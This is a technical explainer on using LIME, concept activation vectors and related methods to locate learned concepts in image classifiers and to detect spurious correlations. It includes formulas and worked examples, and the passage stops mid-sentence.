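# Using LIME to locate the image regions behind learned concepts and to detect spurious correlations in image classifiers

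## Shortcuts, learned concepts and how LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for finding which parts of an input account for one output of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced it. Given a picture, LIME hides random parts of it, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear formula to those changes. The formula's weights, laid over the picture, map the regions that raised or lowered the output.

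Researchers often apply LIME to image classifiers, which are usually neural networks that take in a picture and return a score for each label on a fixed list. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a wolf in snow as "wolf". It could have based the label on the animal or on the snow, and you can't tell which from the score. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a husky-and-wolf classifier to rely on snow in this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates causal cues, such as the body of a car, from spurious ones, such as the highway behind it. Ordinary training doesn't stop a network from using only the highway. Testing on more photographs may not reveal the problem, because if the cars in the test pictures are also on highways, the accuracy will look excellent.

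### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between an image property and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines the term relative to the task. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong.

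The survey's running example is sorting bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. If the sorting should depend on the bird's own characteristics, the link between a watery background and the label "waterbird" is spurious, even though waterbirds do spend more time near water. If the goal were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Other spurious correlations come from the way people collect pictures. If every waterbird photograph in a dataset happened to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that dataset, despite having nothing to do with birds.

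A shortcut is a spurious correlation in the data that a particular trained classifier relies on. A network might still identify wolves by their ears and muzzle even if every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Someone has to examine the network to find out whether it relies on the snow, because counting snowy pictures only measures the correlation in the data.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) had earlier defined shortcuts only by behaviour, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed.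 At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, number of white pixels, position), and no test with the same layout can distinguish them. A more worrying case is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

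Changing the test pictures is the direct way to expose a shortcut, but someone has to suspect the metal token before building the test. Explanation maps might help people notice such a shortcut in the first place, which is much of their appeal.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why networks take shortcuts when the proper features are also in the data. Training rewards correct labels however the network reaches them, so the network tends to rely on cues that are easier to learn. If the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, the shortcut may even predict the labels better on the available data. Very large networks can also memorise the few training pictures that break the pattern, and so fit the training data without learning anything better.

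### Two senses of "learned concept"

Between the pixels and the label, a network computes layers of intermediate numbers, its activations. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, view the network as two parts. Everything before the last layer turns the picture $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the deep features. The last layer, the decision layer, adds those numbers up with a separate set of weights for each class. The score of class $k$ is

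$$s_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j(x) + b_k$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 deep features. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that makes about two million weights, too many for anyone to read. Wong and colleagues refitted the layer with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and got by with 20 to 30 features per class at a small cost in accuracy.

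In one sense, a learned concept is a single deep feature. The decision layer fixes how much the feature adds to each class score, but the feature has no name. A large weight from feature 812 to "wolf" is informative only if we know whether feature 812 responds to fur or to snow. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe one way to name features. Network dissection measures how far the region where a unit is active overlaps with outlined regions of known concepts, so it needs labelled outlines for every concept it tests. They also cite evidence that a combination of units often represents a concept better than any single unit does.

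In the other sense, researchers start with a named concept and look for a matching direction in the network's activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures that show a concept, such as "striped" (30 were enough in some of their experiments), and a set of random pictures. They record the network's activations for both sets at one chosen layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier defines a flat boundary in the space of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

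A CAV establishes that the layer carries information about stripes. Whether the network uses that information to recognise zebras is a separate matter, and Kim and colleagues measure it with the conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla_a s_k(x)\cdot v_C$$

Here $v_C$ is the CAV for concept $C$, scaled to length one, and $a$ is the activations at the chosen layer. The gradient $\nabla_a s_k(x)$ lists the rates at which the score of class $k$ changes as each activation changes. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score on this picture.

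To move from one picture to a whole class, they define the TCAV score (for Testing with CAVs) as the share of the class's pictures with positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

with $X_k$ the set of pictures of class $k$. Only the sign counts. A score near 1 means that stripes push almost every zebra picture towards "zebra", possibly by a tiny amount.

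The two senses overlap at the decision layer, where a single deep feature corresponds to a vector with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient at this layer is the list of weights for class $k$, so the sensitivity is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For a single feature, the sensitivity is the weight $w_{kj}$. To get a sensitivity that varies from picture to picture, an analyst has to choose an earlier layer.

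Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that the TCAV score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. The variance of the TCAV score may not shrink in the same way, because a sensitivity of zero can still become positive or negative from run to run, but averaging over several runs helps. Other work they review found that the CAV for one concept differs between layers, gets mixed up with related concepts, and can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, which is a problem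 for using CAVs to locate things.

### The LIME procedure for images

LIME first divides the picture into $d$ superpixels, connected groups of similar pixels that it will hide or show together. By default, its code does this with an algorithm called Quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. As Garreau (2022) explains in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, the algorithm estimates how densely other pixels crowd around each point, links each pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density, and cuts every link longer than a set distance. The connected groups that remain are the superpixels. Users can't know in advance how many there will be, and flat areas tend to split into many pieces. In one of Garreau's examples, a fairly uniform patch was split into 56.

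SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) uses the same five coordinates and lets the user request a number of superpixels, $K$. *gSLICr* (2015), which presents a fast implementation, describes the steps. In a picture of $N$ pixels, SLIC places centres on a grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/K}$, then repeatedly assigns pixels to nearby centres and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. The distance from a pixel to a centre is the colour distance plus $m/S$ times the distance in position, so a larger $m$ gives more compact superpixels. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel picture with $K=49$ starts with centres 32 pixels apart.

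The choice of segmentation algorithm matters because each superpixel becomes one coefficient in the final fit. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found other algorithms more suitable than Quickshift in a study of biological images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) argues that segmentation is part of the explanation method itself.

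Next, LIME draws random masks. A mask is a list $z'$ of $d$ zeros and ones, where one means a superpixel stays and zero means LIME hides it. The 2016 paper first picks at random how many superpixels to keep, so its altered copies range from almost intact to almost blank. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains that the code instead keeps each superpixel independently with probability 0.5. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a probability of 0.7, which leaves the copies closer to the original.

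LIME has to replace the superpixels it hides with something else. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed them out, while the LIME code fills each one with its mean colour unless the user picks another. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses a generative model to fill them with plausible content, because flat patches leave unnatural artefacts that can mislead the classifier.

LIME then runs the model on every copy, 1,000 of them by default, and records one number for each. It needs no access to the model's insides, which is the meaning of "model-agnostic". Finally it fits the surrogate, the simple model that stands in for the complicated one around this picture. Ribeiro and colleagues state the objective as

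$$\xi(x) = \underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{\text{copies } z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

with these symbols:

- $x$ is the original picture and $\xi(x)$ its explanation, the surrogate that wins the minimisation.
- $f$ is the function under explanation. Its value is the target, the number that LIME records for each copy.
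- $G$ is the family of allowed surrogates, and $g$ is one of them. For images it is nearly always linear: $g(z') = w_0 + w_1z'_1 + \dots + w_dz'_d$.
- $z$ is an altered copy of the picture and $z'$ is its mask; the sum runs over all the copies.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of a copy, larger the closer the copy is to the original.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error of the surrogate.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated surrogates.

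In the 2016 paper, the penalty is a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights. The procedure first selects that many superpixels with the Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. By default, the code uses ridge regression instead, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the error. Garreau and Mardaoui note that with 1,000 copies and around 100 superpixels, this penalty is too small to have much effect. The usual display highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights.

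The paper proposes weighting each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The code measures distance between masks, which depends only on how many superpixels are missing. With the default settings, a copy that lacks a tenth of its superpixels gets a weight of about 0.98, one that lacks half gets 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths gets 0.02. Because coin flips decide which superpixels to hide, nearly every copy lacks roughly half of them, and most weights are around 0.5. Hardly any copy looks much like the original, so the default settings are only loosely local.

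In a made-up case with two superpixels, the "wolf" score is 0.9 for the full picture, 0.8 with only the snow visible, 0.3 with only the animal, and 0.2 with neither. The surrogate $0.2 + 0.6\,z'_{\text{snow}} + 0.1\,z'_{\text{animal}}$ reproduces all four scores, and the map highlights the snow. If the score is instead 0.9 for the full picture and 0.2 for each of the other three, the classifier needs both regions together, which no linear formula can express. With equal weights on the copies, the best fit gives each region a coefficient of 0.35, and the map looks as though each contributed on its own.

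The target can be any number that the network computes for each perturbed copy of the image, not only a class score. The surrogate's weights form a decision map if the target is a class score, and a concept map if it is a deep feature or the sensitivity to a named concept. A concept map shows which parts of the image activate the concept. Wong and colleagues fitted LIME to deep features, and the method CAVLI combines LIME with CAVs.

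Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. LIME can therefore find a shortcut only if it is confined to part of the image.

### How researchers judge an explanation

Stability is how closely the explanations from repeated runs on the same image and model agree. The masks are random, so two runs can differ. Telnoff and colleagues measure the agreement by ranking the superpixels in each run and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

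Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on the altered copies. The common measure is R squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2}{\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average output and both sums run over the copies. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always guessing the average. In the two-superpixel case above, the first set of scores gives 1 and the second gives two thirds. Stability and fidelity can come apart: with enough copies, the second map would come out the same on every run and still misdescribe the classifier.

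The deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE*, check a map directly against the classifier. Deletion removes pixels from the picture, from most to least important, and tracks the class probability. With a good map, the probability drops fast, so the area under its curve is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a good map gives a large area. Both tests are subject to the fill problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a blank canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they start insertion from a blurred picture.

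They had another motive, which is also relevant to finding shortcuts. Many earlier evaluations compared maps with boxes that people had drawn around the object. If a classifier recognises a car by the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but it would score poorly against the box around the car.

There is still no agreed way to combine these measures. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48 LIME techniques and sorted the problems they address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. About half of the techniques had no public code, and many papers compared their new variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell from this literature which variant to use.

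## Fitting LIME to a feature inside the network

When the target is a deep feature instead of a class score, the superpixels, random masks, fill and weighted regression all stay the same. But fitting to a feature requires some access to the network's internals, so it won't work on a classifier that returns only class scores.

### Changing the target

Wong and colleagues record the feature's normalised activation on each copy,

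$$\hat h_j(z)=\frac{h_j(z)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training pictures. A surrogate weight of 0.7 then means that showing the superpixel raises the feature by about 0.7 standard deviations, averaged over the copies. Normalising doesn't change the order of the superpixels for any one feature, because it divides all their weights by the same number. It does put features with very different ranges on one scale.

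The change takes only a few lines of code, which Wong and Santurkar (2021) published in *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers*. They pass the standard LIME library a short function that returns the normalised features for a batch of images, instead of the usual function that returns class probabilities. They fill hidden superpixels with black, so a feature that responds to dark patches or hard edges may rise when LIME hides a region. That would give the region a negative weight because of the black fill rather than the region's own content.

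Their display starts from the three superpixels with the largest absolute weights. For a feature they want to be active, it shows only the superpixels among those three with positive weights and greys out the rest of the image. A reader may therefore see one or two regions without knowing that another suppressed the feature.

In an invented example, a photograph of a baseball player in front of a fence is divided into three superpixels: player, fence and grass. With the score for "ballplayer" as the target, LIME gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. With one particular deep feature as the target, it gives them weights of 0, 0.7 and 0.1. The decision map shows that the fence matters for the label, and the concept map shows that this feature responds mostly to the fence. Neither map shows whether the fence affects the label through this feature, because that also depends on the feature's coefficient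 in the decision layer.

The class score is a weighted sum of the features, and least squares (with or without the ridge penalty) has a convenient property: if the target is a weighted sum, the fitted weights are the same weighted sum. So if LIME uses the same copies for every target,

$$D_{k,i}=\sum_j \beta_{kj}\,C_{j,i}$$

where $D_{k,i}$ is the weight of superpixel $i$ in the decision map for class $k$, $C_{j,i}$ is its weight in the concept map for feature $j$, and $\beta_{kj}$ is the decision layer's coefficient for the normalised feature. Suppose the coefficient from this feature to "ballplayer" is 0.4:

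| | Player | Fence | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept map of the feature | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The same, times 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| All other features together | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Decision map for "ballplayer" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Nearly all of the fence's 0.3 comes through this one feature. If the coefficient were zero, the concept map would look the same but would have no bearing on the ballplayer label. If the coefficient were negative, the fence's effect on this feature would count against the label. The grass's zero in the decision map comes from two small effects that cancel.

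The sum is exact only for the raw class score, because probabilities also depend on the scores of all the other classes. It also requires both maps to come from the same image. Wong and colleagues use concept maps to get a general idea of what a feature responds to, and usually compute them on a different image.

### A decision layer small enough to read

Concept maps help with debugging only if someone can look at most of the features that matter for a class. Nobody can do that with 2,048 features per class, and someone who looks only at the ten with the largest weights will miss other features that together classify almost as accurately as those ten. Wong and colleagues tested this on a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 74.03% with all its features, 58.46% when each class could use only its ten features with the largest weights, and 55.22% when each class could use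 all but those ten.

This is why they refit the decision layer, with a penalty called the elastic net. In its regression form, the problem is

$$\min_{\beta,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta+\beta_0-y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\Bigl(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Bigr)$$

Here $X$ holds the normalised features of the $N$ training pictures, $y$ the values to predict, and $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ the coefficients and the constant, while $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of absolute values, $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, pushes coefficients to exactly zero. The squared term tends to keep strongly correlated features together instead of picking one of them. Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the first effect dominates. For classification, they replace the squared error with the corresponding loss for class labels.

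They solve the problem for 100 values of $\lambda$, starting from one so large that the layer uses no features, and choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out pictures is within 5% of the best. Much of their technical work went into making this feasible. On a test problem with 50,000 pictures, a standard solver took nearly 13 hours and theirs took 33 minutes, though theirs ran on a graphics card. Their solver took about six hours on all of ImageNet.

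The sparse layer selected for the standard network reached 72.24% accuracy, less than two points below the original. Keeping only its ten largest features per class gave 69.78%, while removing them reduced accuracy to 10.84%, so ten maps per class now cover most of what the classifier uses. The drop from adding a sparse layer was larger on a set of ten kinds of scene, where accuracy fell from 83.30% to 77.40%.

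The sparse network computes the same features as the original but combines them differently, so a shortcut in one may be weaker or absent in the other.

To see what a surviving feature responds to, Wong and colleagues rank the test pictures by how strongly each activates it and run LIME on the top ones. If the feature matters when its values are low, they use the bottom ones instead. All their figures use one picture per feature. They report that its superpixels were representative of those from more pictures, but give no measurement. Beside the LIME result they show a feature visualisation, an artificial image adjusted by computer to activate the feature strongly.

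For the class "quill", they think the sparse layer relies more on "salient class characteristics", such as a feather-like texture and the glass bottle in the background. But the bottle isn't part of a quill, and it would count as spurious by the test they use later in the same paper.

### What the annotators saw

Wong and colleagues ran three studies of image classifiers with paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and none of them showed anyone LIME superpixels.

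In the simulation study, annotators tried to predict the classifier's behaviour from visualisations of five features it used for an unnamed class, each shown with an importance from 0 to 100. They chose which of three photographs matched best, and were right if they picked the one to which the classifier gave the highest probability for that class. They succeeded in 63.02% of the tasks with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the original dense layer, compared with 33.33% for guessing. With the sparse layer, they still scored 57.33% when the correct photograph belonged to a different class, so they weren't simply spotting the right kind of object.

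This is good evidence that sparse layers are easier to understand, but it comes from an unusual network. The researchers had trained it to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because such "robust" networks give much more legible feature visualisations. Its sparse version was 57.65% accurate and used about 39 features per class. The study doesn't show whether LIME superpixels would have helped annotators as much, on this network or an ordinary one.

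The second study looked for spurious correlations in a standard ResNet-50. For each kind of decision layer, the researchers picked 1,000 pairs of classes in which both classes gave substantial weight to the same feature. For each pair (marimbas and ice lollies in the sample task), annotators saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most. The photographs were shown whole, with their class labels but with nothing marking the relevant region. Annotators said whether the photographs shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and judged for each class whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. The researchers counted a pattern as spurious if annotators judged that it belonged to the surroundings.

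Using two classes was sensible because six images from a single class, such as marimbas, would have too much in common. Annotators found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one, and judged a smaller fraction of the patterns spurious.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, object that pictures from two different classes can share several things, so annotators may name the wrong one. Their workers saw the five most activating photographs, a heatmap over each, and computer-altered versions that amplified the feature. One heatmap showed that a feature responded to the ground and not to the water or sky. Another covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the amplified picture showed that the feature responded to the wires. The workers judged 160 of 1,160 combinations of class and feature to be spurious.

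LIME could have supplied the missing highlighting in the study by Wong and colleagues. I expect it would highlight the ground well but the wires poorly, because a superpixel that contains thin wires will usually also contain part of the cougar.

The researchers got causal evidence by editing pictures. They took a pattern that annotators had called spurious, found pictures of it with a search engine, and blended it into photographs of other classes, in regions they had marked by hand. Their blog post *Debuggable Deep Networks* reports that adding a chain-link fence behind people playing basketball or tennis changed the prediction from "basketball" or "racket" to "ballplayer". Adding water to other pictures changed the prediction to "snorkel".

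These edits worked consistently on the sparse classifier but only in some cases on the dense one, and Wong and colleagues give examples but no success rate. A pasted fence also hides what was behind it, perhaps a basketball court, which could explain why the classifier dropped the old label. But hiding the background doesn't explain why the new label is "ballplayer", so the fence very probably raises the score for that label. Annotators identified the fence by looking at whole photographs, without using LIME.

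The third study concerned mistakes. For a picture with true class $l$ and predicted class $p$, Wong and colleagues score each feature by

$$\gamma_j=(\beta_{pj}-\beta_{lj})\,\hat h_j(x)$$

which is the feature's contribution to the wrong class minus its contribution to the right one. In the robust network, setting the single highest-scoring feature to zero corrected 26% of the errors. Annotators then judged whether feature visualisations matched the misclassified pictures, without knowing either label. They accepted the top feature of the wrong class 70.70% of the time, against 16.63% for a random feature. So the pattern behind the mistake was usually visible in the picture, though, again, synthesised images did the explaining.

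LIME did contribute findings in the same paper's experiments on text, where Wong and colleagues ran it on every sentence in the validation set and averaged each word's weight for each feature. In a toxic-comment classifier whose developers had tried to remove bias, words for religions, nationalities and other identities made up 43% of the words displayed for features that signalled *non-toxic*. They confirmed that such words affected predictions by adding "christianity" to toxic sentences, which changed the sparse classifier's prediction 74.4% of the time and the original's 62.2%.

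This work did not do the same for images. The obstacle is that each photograph has its own superpixels, whereas the same word appears in many sentences, so its weights can be averaged. *Debuggable Deep Networks* notes that there was no automatic tool for splitting images into meaningful parts the way sentences split into words.

### What the most activating picture leaves out

A concept map of the top picture shows a feature at its most extreme. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a feature's influence such pictures account for. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation picture. (A channel is a grid of activations for one feature; averaging each grid at the end of the last block gives the deep features.) They then calculated the share of the total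 change that came from the pictures that activated the channel most.

In the last block, the 100 pictures out of 50,000 (0.2%) that activated the feature most strongly accounted for about 2% of the effect, and the top 10% accounted for 39%. A picture in the top 100 therefore matters about ten times as much as an average one, but there are so few of them that most of the effect comes from other pictures. Wong and colleagues show one strongly activating picture.

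This matters more because a feature can respond to different things at different activation levels. Channel 136 in the last block, which Oikarinen and Weng examined, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A LIME map of the picture that activates it most would presumably highlight snow. If the decision layer gave the channel a large coefficient for "husky", the classifier would appear to use snow to recognize huskies, even though the channel might be responding to the dog in most husky pictures.

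*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that methods that consider only activations above a high threshold can label a feature uninterpretable even though it has a clear meaning at lower activations.

By contrast, Singla and Feizi found that the pattern workers identified from a feature's top five pictures within a class also appeared in the top 65 for 95% of features. The two results are compatible because Singla and Feizi looked only at strong activations within a single class, in a robust network, while the snow-and-dogs channel comes from an ordinary network and changes meaning across classes and activation levels. The top picture seems to be a reasonable guide to strong activations within its own class but a poor guide to other activations.

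Pictures that produce mid-level activations may be especially useful for finding shortcuts. A picture that activates "ballplayer" most strongly probably contains the player, the fence and other things that go with baseball, so it gives little evidence about which of them causes the activation. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) finds that pictures with mid-level activations of a class output can include counterexamples, where the object appears without its usual companion. LIME can be applied to any picture, so an analyst could run it on pictures from several activation levels and several classes and check whether the highlighted regions still show the same thing.

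Some features have no single meaning. *NeuroInspect* (2023) shows features whose most activating pictures contain several unrelated concepts, and warns that a few pictures can mislead. Each LIME map might be accurate for its own picture, but the label someone gives the feature would depend on which picture they saw.

A more recent response is to replace the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$, with only a few entries active at a time, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list. Training minimises

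$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The second term is the same kind of penalty that made the decision layer sparse, but here it acts on the activations. The hope is that each entry ends up with one meaning. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them.

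People usually explain the new features by looking at the patches where each one is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) argue in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that this can be badly wrong, because mixing between patches lets a feature fire at one patch in response to something in another. They take the feature's activation as the target and look for the input patches that produced it. One method they try is KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME that also fits a linear surrogate to masked copies of the image but weights the copies differently.

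A feature labeled "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but the input that activated it was a heap of spilled pills. It activated only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face, and a linear surrogate can't express that joint requirement.

Such displaced features were rare in the early layers. At layer 22, Han and colleagues inspected 100 features by eye and judged about 14% of them to be displaced, though they admit this judgement is subjective. They also ran an insertion test that measured the feature's activation instead of a class probability. Patches chosen by their effect on the feature restored its activation better than patches chosen by where it was active. This is a good reason to treat a feature as a target, as LIME does, instead of just plotting where it is active, but it doesn't favour LIME in particular, since a method that traces relevance backwards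 through the transformer beat KernelSHAP in the same test.

### Surrogates that take concepts as inputs

So far the surrogate's inputs have been regions of one picture. Oikarinen and Weng keep a feature as the target but use named concepts as the inputs, and fit the surrogate across a whole dataset:

$$h_j(x)\approx\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in picture $x$. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. To choose the concepts, they use the solver that Wong and colleagues wrote for decision layers, followed by a search that keeps at most ten. For the snow-and-dogs channel, one such formula starts with snowmobile, ski and sled.

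Because the fit uses pictures from the feature's whole activation range, it can reveal a second role that doesn't appear in the pictures with the highest activations. Unlike LIME, it names concepts but doesn't locate them in the image, and it can identify a fence only if "fence" is on the list of concepts.

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, use the features as the surrogate's inputs instead of its output. For each class, they train a set of decision trees to predict whether the classifier gets a picture wrong. The input for channel $k$ is the channel's normalised mean activation plus the normalised average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. The activation reflects what is in the picture, and the gradient reflects what affects the decision.

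They then calculate how much each channel contributed to the surrogate's output, $\alpha_k$, and turn the contributions into a map:

$$S=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

$A^k$ is the channel's grid of activations, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM, a common way to map a classifier's decision, uses the same formula with the average gradients in place of $\alpha_k$. Dammu and Shah treat their own map as showing the features that properly belong to the class, and the Grad-CAM map as showing what the classifier used. They flag a possible shortcut when the classifier labels a picture correctly but the two maps differ by more than a set amount. In their examples, the classifier recognised racquets by the tennis court, trains by the tracks and boatpersons by the water.

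The method's weak point is its assumption that features which predict errors belong to the object. Dammu and Shah concede that the surrogate may accept a shortcut as genuine if the data has no counterexamples. It may do so even when the data has them. If a classifier depends on tennis courts to recognize racquets, it will tend to fail on racquets photographed elsewhere, so the court is an excellent predictor of whether it gets a racquet right. The surrogates predicted errors on ImageNet with an average accuracy of 99.93%, but this doesn't show whether they used the racquet or the court.

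The method flagged 18,062 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Many of these repeat the same few associations, and Dammu and Shah leave it to future work to have people check how many are shortcuts.

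## Locating a named concept and comparing it with the decision

Dammu and Shah flag a possible shortcut when two maps of the same picture disagree, but the maps are unlabelled, so someone still has to recognise the highlighted area as a tennis court. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) instead examines how much a single decision depends on a concept the analyst has chosen, for example how much the label "buffalo" depends on the grassland in the picture. The method fits one LIME surrogate to the class output and another to the concept, then measures how similar the two resulting maps are.

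### How CAVLI computes its score

The analyst first trains a CAV for the concept, which is a direction in a layer's activations. SLIC divides the picture into superpixels, and random masks produce the altered copies, as in ordinary LIME. CAVLI records two numbers for each copy $z$. One is the class output $f_k(z)$. The other is the conceptual sensitivity $S_{C,k}(z)$, the rate at which the class output changes as the activations move along the CAV. It then fits a surrogate to each:

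$$f_k(z)\approx d_0+\sum_i d_i z'_i \qquad\qquad S_{C,k}(z)\approx c_0+\sum_i c_i z'_i$$

The weights $d_i$ form the decision map and the weights $c_i$ the concept map. Both surrogates use the same copies and the same superpixels, so the two maps match up region by region. CAVLI compares them with the Pearson correlation,

$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}}$$

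where $\bar c$ and $\bar d$ are the average weights. Finally, it multiplies the correlation by the sensitivity on the original picture $x$, which gives the Concept Dependency Score:

$$\mathrm{CDS}=\gamma\cdot S_{C,k}(x)$$

Shukla and colleagues include the second factor so that relevant concepts get higher scores. CAVLI takes more computation than plain LIME, because it computes a gradient as well as an output for each copy.

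As an invented example, take a photograph of a husky with four superpixels: the head, the body and two patches of snow. The concept is "snow". Suppose two classifiers happen to have the same concept map but different decision maps:

| | Head | Body | Snow, left | Snow, right | Correlation with concept map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept map for "snow" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Decision map, classifier A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
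| Decision map, classifier B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.95 |

If the sensitivity is 0.4 in both cases, classifier A scores −0.38 and classifier B scores +0.38. This is the intended behaviour, because A relies on the dog and B relies on the snowy regions.

If A's sensitivity is instead −0.4, moving the activations towards "snow" lowers its "husky" output. Its score becomes (−0.95) × (−0.4) = +0.38, the same as B's. A classifier that relies on the dog, and for which snow counts against the label, therefore gets the same score as one that relies on snow. Averaging over many pictures would hide this. Reporting the correlation and the sensitivity separately would distinguish the two classifiers.

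The correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, so a concept map of (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.004) gives the same results as the one in the table, even though weights that small might be only noise. With only a few superpixels, noise can easily produce a large correlation. The correlation also counts every superpixel equally, regardless of its area.

### Sensitivity is not the same as presence

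The concept map may not show where the snow is, because the sensitivity measures how the class output would respond to a little more of the concept, and this response can be small when the concept is in full view. If a classifier already gives "zebra" a probability of 99%, more stripes can hardly raise it. Hiding half the animal may lower this probability and make the output more sensitive to stripes. The striped superpixels would then get negative weights in the map for "striped".

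The choice of layer can make this much worse. Shukla and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on the penultimate layer. If that means the deep features that feed the decision layer, the sensitivity of the raw class score is the same for every copy. The concept map is then zero everywhere and the correlation is undefined. Using the class probability avoids this but creates another problem, which is easiest to see with two classes:

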